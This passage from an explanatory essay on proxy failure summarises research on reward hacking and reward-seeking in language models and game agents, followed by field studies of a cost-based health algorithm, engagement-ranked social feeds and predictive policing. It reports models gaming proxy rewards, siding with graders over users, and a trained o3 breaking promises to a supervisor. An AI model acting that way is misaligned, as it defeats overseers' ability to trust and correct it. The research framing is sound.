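With a correlation of 0.8, the square root becomes 0.6 × √D. Some invented policies show how the guarantee changes:

| Divergence D | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.19 |
| 1 | 0.85 | +0.31 |
| 4 | 1.40 | +0.25 |
| 9 | 1.70 | −0.13 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, but the guarantee improves at first and then disappears. The policy in the last row may still be good, but its proxy score no longer guarantees that. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to raise its proxy score minus a penalty that grows with D.

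Their penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. First, it uses chi-squared divergence, which grows far more than Kullback–Leibler divergence when an agent makes a rare action common. If the reference policy takes an action 1% of the time and the agent takes it 50% of the time, that action adds 0.01 × 49² ≈ 24 to the chi-squared divergence and only about 2 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Second, it compares the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they choose there. An agent that leaves a gate unguarded on one turn has changed a single action, but the rest of the game may be unlike anything the reference policy encounters.

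In tests on traffic control, epidemic response, blood glucose control and language-model training, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on actions. But it requires a decent reference policy, and too strong a penalty makes the agent copy that policy. The right strength is also hard to choose without measuring the true reward for at least some policies.

### A proxy and a true reward, logged together

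*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) returned to a hand-written proxy, which is closer to a price formula than the learned networks used as proxies in Gao's experiments. Sahoo and Shenk trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for three visible features of its answers: citations, legal jargon and length. They also recorded a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, but never used it in training.

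The average proxy score climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. By the end, the two were practically uncorrelated. A test on 320 questions shows what had happened:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong answers | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No readable answer | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Average true reward | 0.100 | 0.035 |

The model had almost stopped answering. The true reward barely reflects this because it scores no answer as halfway between right and wrong, so the drop in wrong answers largely offsets the drop in right ones. The true reward in an experiment is also a measure that people choose, and it can be a poor one.

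Part of the cause was probably a length limit. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and was instructed to put its answer last. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allowed. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses probably ran out of space before they reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether answers were missing for this reason or because the model had learned not to commit to one. Running the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations.

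They also prove that never answering is an optimal response to their proxy. The proof assumes that a model can write equally long and ornate text with or without an answer, so a long text that ends in an answer earns just as much. The model had a reason to leave the answer out only because its length was limited. The results also don't show that the model's legal ability survived. When it did answer, its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but on only about 35 answers, and in a smaller test it got one right out of five.

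### Learning what the grader wants

Researchers have recently asked whether language models learn to pursue the judgement of their grader, the program or person that scores them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high score and acts on it, so it may behave well if it expects the grader to catch cheating. The agent controlling the boat in the lagoon was reward hacking without reward-seeking, because it had no information about being scored.

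In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write in the style the grader prefers, the model gives more weight to the grader's preference than to the users'. The documents set the two preferences against each other because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it.

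They applied the test to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In later stages the model sided more with the grader, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed its behaviour much less. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds a test of honesty in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs for its task:

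| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the other model when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test given under that belief would have made it look like an improvement.

Tests on models with known habits give the method some support. In two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. The increase during o3's training was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, writes that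 models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but the Olmo 3 result suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model or the training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, to predict which habits training will spread. In the equation's simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and relative success. Suppose an agent builds an expensive army in half its training games, and training makes those games 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The share of games with expensive armies then rises from 50% to 55%, even if the agent was winning for some other reason. In the paper's simplest experiment, a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones.

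Van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their trait selection decomposition quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because seeking reward can work in many kinds of task, while a trick like circling a lagoon works in only one game. This hypothesis could help explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differ, but nobody has shown that varied training causes the difference.

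### What applies to a fixed rule

The best-of-n results apply most directly to a hand-designed agent, because best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged. It scores a list and takes the top entry, as a price-based agent does with its moves. Gao's values of α and β apply to text and reward models, so a game designer can't use them to locate the peak. But the shape of the curve agrees with the earlier theory, in which comparing 30 moves does little harm and comparing far more may do some.

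Pan's thresholds matter whenever a designer runs an old formula on a faster computer, because the agent can then look further ahead. Suppose an agent earns credit for the price of every enemy unit it destroys, and the enemy keeps recruiting. An agent that looks one turn ahead attacks whatever it can reach. An agent that looks 20 turns ahead may find that killing the enemy leader ends the supply of recruits, and spare the leader so that it can keep earning credit. This is the same kind of loop as the boat's, and the agent can fall into it without training. Unlike a learning agent, it can't discover the loop by accident in one game and repeat it in the next.

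A hand-designed agent can also pick up useless settings if its designer tries hundreds of them and keeps the ones that win, because a useless setting may survive when it happens to be paired with a useful one. The designer can use the previous version as the reference policy and test a new version more carefully when it plays very differently. During play, the closest equivalent to Laidlaw's penalty is a limit on how far the agent may depart from ordinary moves, as in a quantilizer.

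The reward-seeking seen in trained systems doesn't occur in a price-based agent, because the agent has no beliefs about who is judging it. Telling it that the judges prefer scouts can't change its behaviour. To change what it values, someone has to edit the formula, and anyone who reads the formula can see what it rewards.

Goodfriend could reduce the weight of price during training because RAISocketAI was learning from its wins, and the finished agent no longer needed the price-based reward. A hand-designed agent does not learn from its wins and uses the same price list in every game. Its designer can reduce the weight of price only by adding a rule, such as one that ignores prices whenever the agent can kill the enemy leader that turn.

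## Field studies of automated decisions that rely on a stand-in

Hospitals, social media companies and police departments also use software that ranks options by an easily available number. The results affect people's lives, whereas an agent that values units badly only loses a game that can be replayed. The best-documented case closely resembles valuing units by price, because the number is also an amount of money.

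### Health-care cost as a measure of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Patients who enrol get dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are limited because they are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, these algorithms assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

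Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusually full access to a widely used algorithm, including its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

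Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. These counts depend partly on which illnesses doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

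The cause was the quantity that the manufacturer had chosen to predict, which was total medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm predicted this about equally well for both groups:

| Patients with equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending in the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
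| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Anyone who checked the scores only against spending would have found little wrong. But health systems and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients among those with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less among those with the same specific illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including poor transport, demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. All of these can reduce the care a patient receives without reducing the patient's need for it. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

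A knight costs 40 gold whoever buys it, but the cost of a patient's care depends on the patient's circumstances as well as the illness. Using that cost to measure illness therefore produces errors in the same direction for a whole group, so they don't cancel out when a hospital enrols many patients.

### Predicting illness instead

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated removing the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score. They replaced white patients above the 97th percentile of scores with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

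That figure probably overstates what a real algorithm could achieve. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which nobody would have known in advance. As described, it also never brought in sick white patients from below the threshold.

A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only what each predicted, and tested them on patients whose records they had not used for training. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%:

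| Quantity predicted | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Proportion who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A random 3% of patients would have about 3% of the chronic conditions. The 3% with the highest predicted spending have 3.5 times as many, so spending is a useful proxy overall. Selecting patients by predicted illness instead finds almost five times as many conditions as random selection, and nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients compared with selecting by spending. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss how much the choice of measure affects who gets help.

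Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers' test didn't show a reliable difference. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

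The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the company kept the same data and training method but replaced predicted spending with an index that combined predictions of health and spending. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This result comes from patient records, so it doesn't show how many more people enrolled or whether they became healthier.

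The manufacturer's original choice to predict cost was defensible. The programme was partly meant to save money, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used algorithms had also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But care-management programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other spending, such as spending on primary care. Even a manager who cared only about money might therefore do better to predict avoidable spending.

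Illness is also a proxy, because the programme's true goal is to help patients, and the sickest patient may not be the one it can help most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most.

### What researchers have done since

Later work has mostly tried to help designers find such problems earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) uses the health-cost case to illustrate label bias, which means training a model on a biased proxy instead of the outcome that matters. Designers using the checklist consider whether the quantity they predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an organisation that pays for health care reported using algorithms in almost every part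 of its business. But according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking algorithms already in use for bias.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity. The researchers used it to choose between total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions as the outcome to predict. They report that 1,024 records (3% of the available data), split equally between Black and white patients, were enough to identify the least biased outcome. A hospital could therefore run this check before training a full model, but the method can only compare recorded outcomes.

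*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examines the health-cost case to study how the choice of inputs matters. Adding an input can improve an algorithm's predictions of cost while making its ranking of patients by need worse. In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from any clinic. The nearby patient will cost $8,000 next year and the distant one $4,000. An algorithm given only their illnesses predicts $6,000 for both and ranks them equally. If the designer adds distance to the inputs, the algorithm can predict both costs exactly, but it then ranks the distant patient lower.

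### Is this Goodhart's law?

On a narrow reading, the algorithm's failure is a biased choice of label, or a form of measurement error, rather than an example of Goodhart's law. Spending was a misleading measure of need before anyone relied on it. The knight and the scout don't fit Goodhart's original statement for the same reason. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, and the algorithm went wrong without any patient or doctor manipulating anything.

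*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) uses a broader term, "proxy failure", and attributes the failure to the mismatch between cost and need. It also argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The broader view is also supported by the way ranking patients by predicted spending turned existing inequality in spending into unequal access to a further service. As the example of the distant patient shows, trying harder to predict the proxy can also make the ranking worse, even though the relation between cost and need stays the same.

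The narrow view better describes the cause in this case, which matters for the remedy. If heavy use had corrupted a good measure, hospitals could have helped by relying on it less. But relying less on spending would have left them with a weaker way to find sick patients. Predicting illness instead of spending improved the selection.

### A general theory of proxy failure

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose that a single mechanism explains failures of this kind in government, business, biology and computing. They describe a regulator that has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. An agent can be anything subject to selection. In the earlier rat-catching story, the regulator was the French colonial government in Hanoi, its goal was fewer rats, the agents were the residents and the proxy was the number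 of tails.

They argue that pressure towards failure arises under two conditions and grows with the stakes. First, agents must be rewarded or selected according to the proxy. Second, the system must be complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy serve the goal less well than others. The school contractors in Texarkana, for instance, could raise pupils' scores by teaching the answers instead of the subject.

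The pressure doesn't always lead to failure. A company that rewards its sales staff for the number of calls they make may get short, useless ones, but its managers have a reason to intervene because the company will lose money if this goes on too long. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when the authorities rewarded it for the number of nails, and a single enormous nail when they switched to weight.

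Several of their examples involve no intention to cheat:

- Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns that arrive first survive. In one litter, 18 newborns reached the pouch to compete for 13 teats. The race favours strong forearms, even in a newborn that is otherwise weaker than its rivals.
- The brain uses dopamine signals as a rough measure of how valuable an action is. Addictive drugs raise the signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug.

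At Lincoln Electric, by contrast, typists who earned money for each keystroke apparently sat tapping the same key during their lunch hours.

When a regulator changes a failing proxy, agents may find a way round the new one, a cycle that John and colleagues call a proxy treadmill. Wesnoth's special rule for nearly promoted enemies went through this cycle once, because players could still get round the first version.

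The journal published the theory with 20 commentaries. Nonacs objected that the marsupial race and the peacock's tail are not failures. A peahen that picks a showy mate tends to have showy sons, who attract mates in turn, so her choice serves her own goal. John and colleagues replied that failure always depends on whose goal one has in mind, and that a choice which benefits an individual can harm the population. This is a fair answer, but they concede that any system can be described as succeeding at some goal, so the theory can be tested only after somebody has specified the goal.

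Ullman and Bridgers pointed to deliberate misunderstandings, such as a child who is told to put a tablet down, places it on the table and keeps watching. The parent's goal is clear and there is no score to maximise. John and colleagues preferred to leave such cases out, because a numerical proxy lets researchers use the mathematics of optimisation.

Two other commentaries recommended using several proxies. John and colleagues agreed that this can reduce the risk of failure or delay it. But they argued that if a system makes consistent choices, its proxies in effect combine into a single score, which can also fail. Similarly, if a game designer adds terms for villages and the leader's safety to a sum of prices, the result is still a single score that can fail.

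The most useful exchange for the health-cost case began when Kapeller and colleagues noted that a proxy can fail for reasons other than optimisation. In reply, John and colleagues distinguished open proxy failure, where the measure is poor for reasons unrelated to its use, from closed proxy failure, where optimisation makes it worse. Their original theory covered only the closed type. They now accept the term "proxy failure" for both because so many commentators had used it that way, but they warn that the two types can need opposite remedies. Relying more on the proxy may still help with an open failure, but it tends to make a closed one worse.

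The health-cost case is mainly an open failure by this definition, and so is an agent's preference for the knight over the scout. An opponent who leaves a knight out as bait produces a closed failure.

### Engagement as a measure of what users value

Social media companies commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as how likely a user is to reply, share or linger. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement. Companies can easily record these actions for every user, but people sometimes spend time on things they would rather not see.

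In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far engagement and user satisfaction diverge. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten in the user's engagement-ranked feed, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

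| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Users want such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Users want such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time overall, and about 45% of the time among political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform, so it succeeded by its own measure. But by users' stated preferences, it was barely better than the chronological feed overall and worse for political tweets.

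Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by those stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A more accurate measure of what users want may therefore do little to make debate more civil, if that is also a goal. When the researchers also broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards the other side fell greatly, and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

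The study has clear limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and twenty tweets are a tiny fraction of what a platform can choose from. It also compared the feeds at only one point in time, so it could not detect a feedback loop in which people learn to write angrier tweets because the algorithm promotes them, making both feeds worse.

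Not everyone agrees that stated preferences are the right standard. John and colleagues mention Becker and Murphy's well-known economic argument that an addict's behaviour reflects the addict's preferences by definition. On that view, users who linger on an angry post want to see it, so engagement can hardly fail as a proxy for what they want.

Later studies have continued both lines of work. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, labelled the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared these values with how strongly the algorithm promoted each post, and traced the mismatch to tensions within engagement. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment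 with about 20 million posts. It compared an engagement feed and a chronological feed with a third that gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who posted extremely often. Changing the measure in this way reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, at least for this platform and period.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Nobody has a complete record of crime, so designers of risk and policing tools often use arrests or police records instead. These stand-ins fail in different ways depending on whether the tool assesses people or places.

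Some tools that estimate how likely a person is to offend again are trained on arrest records, which makes arrest a stand-in for offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that the chance of arrest for a violent crime varies greatly with the type of offence and the location. In an invented example, 30% of the people in each of two groups offend again, but police arrest 60% of reoffenders in the first group and 20% in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are then 18% and 6%, and a tool trained on these records will rate the second group a third as risky as the first. The paper warns that tools can severely underestimate the risk for some groups in this way, including sex offenders.

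Arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders, the opposite of the racial bias people might expect. One explanation the researchers consider is that police put fewer resources into the least serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. But their estimates of the effect of race depended on which crimes they included, so a designer could not use those estimates as a simple correction.

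Tools for assessing places predict where crime will happen and recommend where to send patrols. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes crimes that the public reports from crimes that officers discover. The software's recommendations can change its future data because officers can discover crimes only where they go. The primer repeats a comparison with earthquakes, for which similar models work well because there are seismographs everywhere.

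Suppose that two districts have equal crime, but past records show 55 crimes in district A and 45 in district B. Each day the department sends its one patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol discovers two crimes there. Residents of each district also report one crime a day. After 100 days, the totals depend on what the department counts:

| Crimes counted | District A | District B | District A's share |
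|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered by police only | 255 | 45 | 85% |
| Discovered and reported | 355 | 145 | 71% |
| Reported by the public only | 155 | 145 | 52% |

District A began with 55% of the recorded crimes, and the patrols alone raised this to 85%. This meets both of John and colleagues' conditions, since the proxy decides where patrols go and patrols raise the proxy without any change in crime. Counting only reported crimes breaks the loop, but *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that such data still reflect differences in how readily people call the police. It also cites a US investigation that found that predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. That finding alone doesn't establish a feedback loop, because the original records could already have been biased.

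Much of the evidence for the loop itself comes from simulations. *FairSense* (2025) reports that Lum and Isaac applied a crime-prediction model to data from Oakland and demonstrated over-policing of minority neighbourhoods. It also simulates a department that sends more police to the 50 locations with the highest predicted crime, to study how unfairness develops over time.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore to compare three systems. Bias grew over time in most scenarios, but not when new crime data shifted police attention to other neighbourhoods. Unfairness between neighbourhoods rose more steadily, especially under the commercial system PredPol and another that relied on recent crimes. The loop therefore tends to occur, but it can weaken or reverse when the pattern of crime changes. This cannot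 happen in my example because crime in its two districts never changes.

### Real stakes and no agreed score

These cases show how a faulty proxy survives inside institutions, which experiments with game agents cannot show. The health-cost algorithm met the industry's usual standard of accuracy, hospitals acted on its scores, and doctors who could have corrected the ranking mostly followed it. Players can see a badly designed game agent make mistakes, but the patients this algorithm harmed were unlikely to notice, because they didn't know what scores equally ill people received.

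Field researchers rarely have an outcome as clear as a win. Campbell and Churchill could swap formulas in Prismata and count the wins, but a hospital can't treat the same patients twice under different scores. Even if it could, its managers, doctors and patients might disagree about whether the better result was fewer emergencies, better health or lower spending. Researchers who study feeds have to decide whether to believe what users say or what they do. In policing, people may agree that the goal is less crime but still can't count the crimes that nobody reports or discovers.
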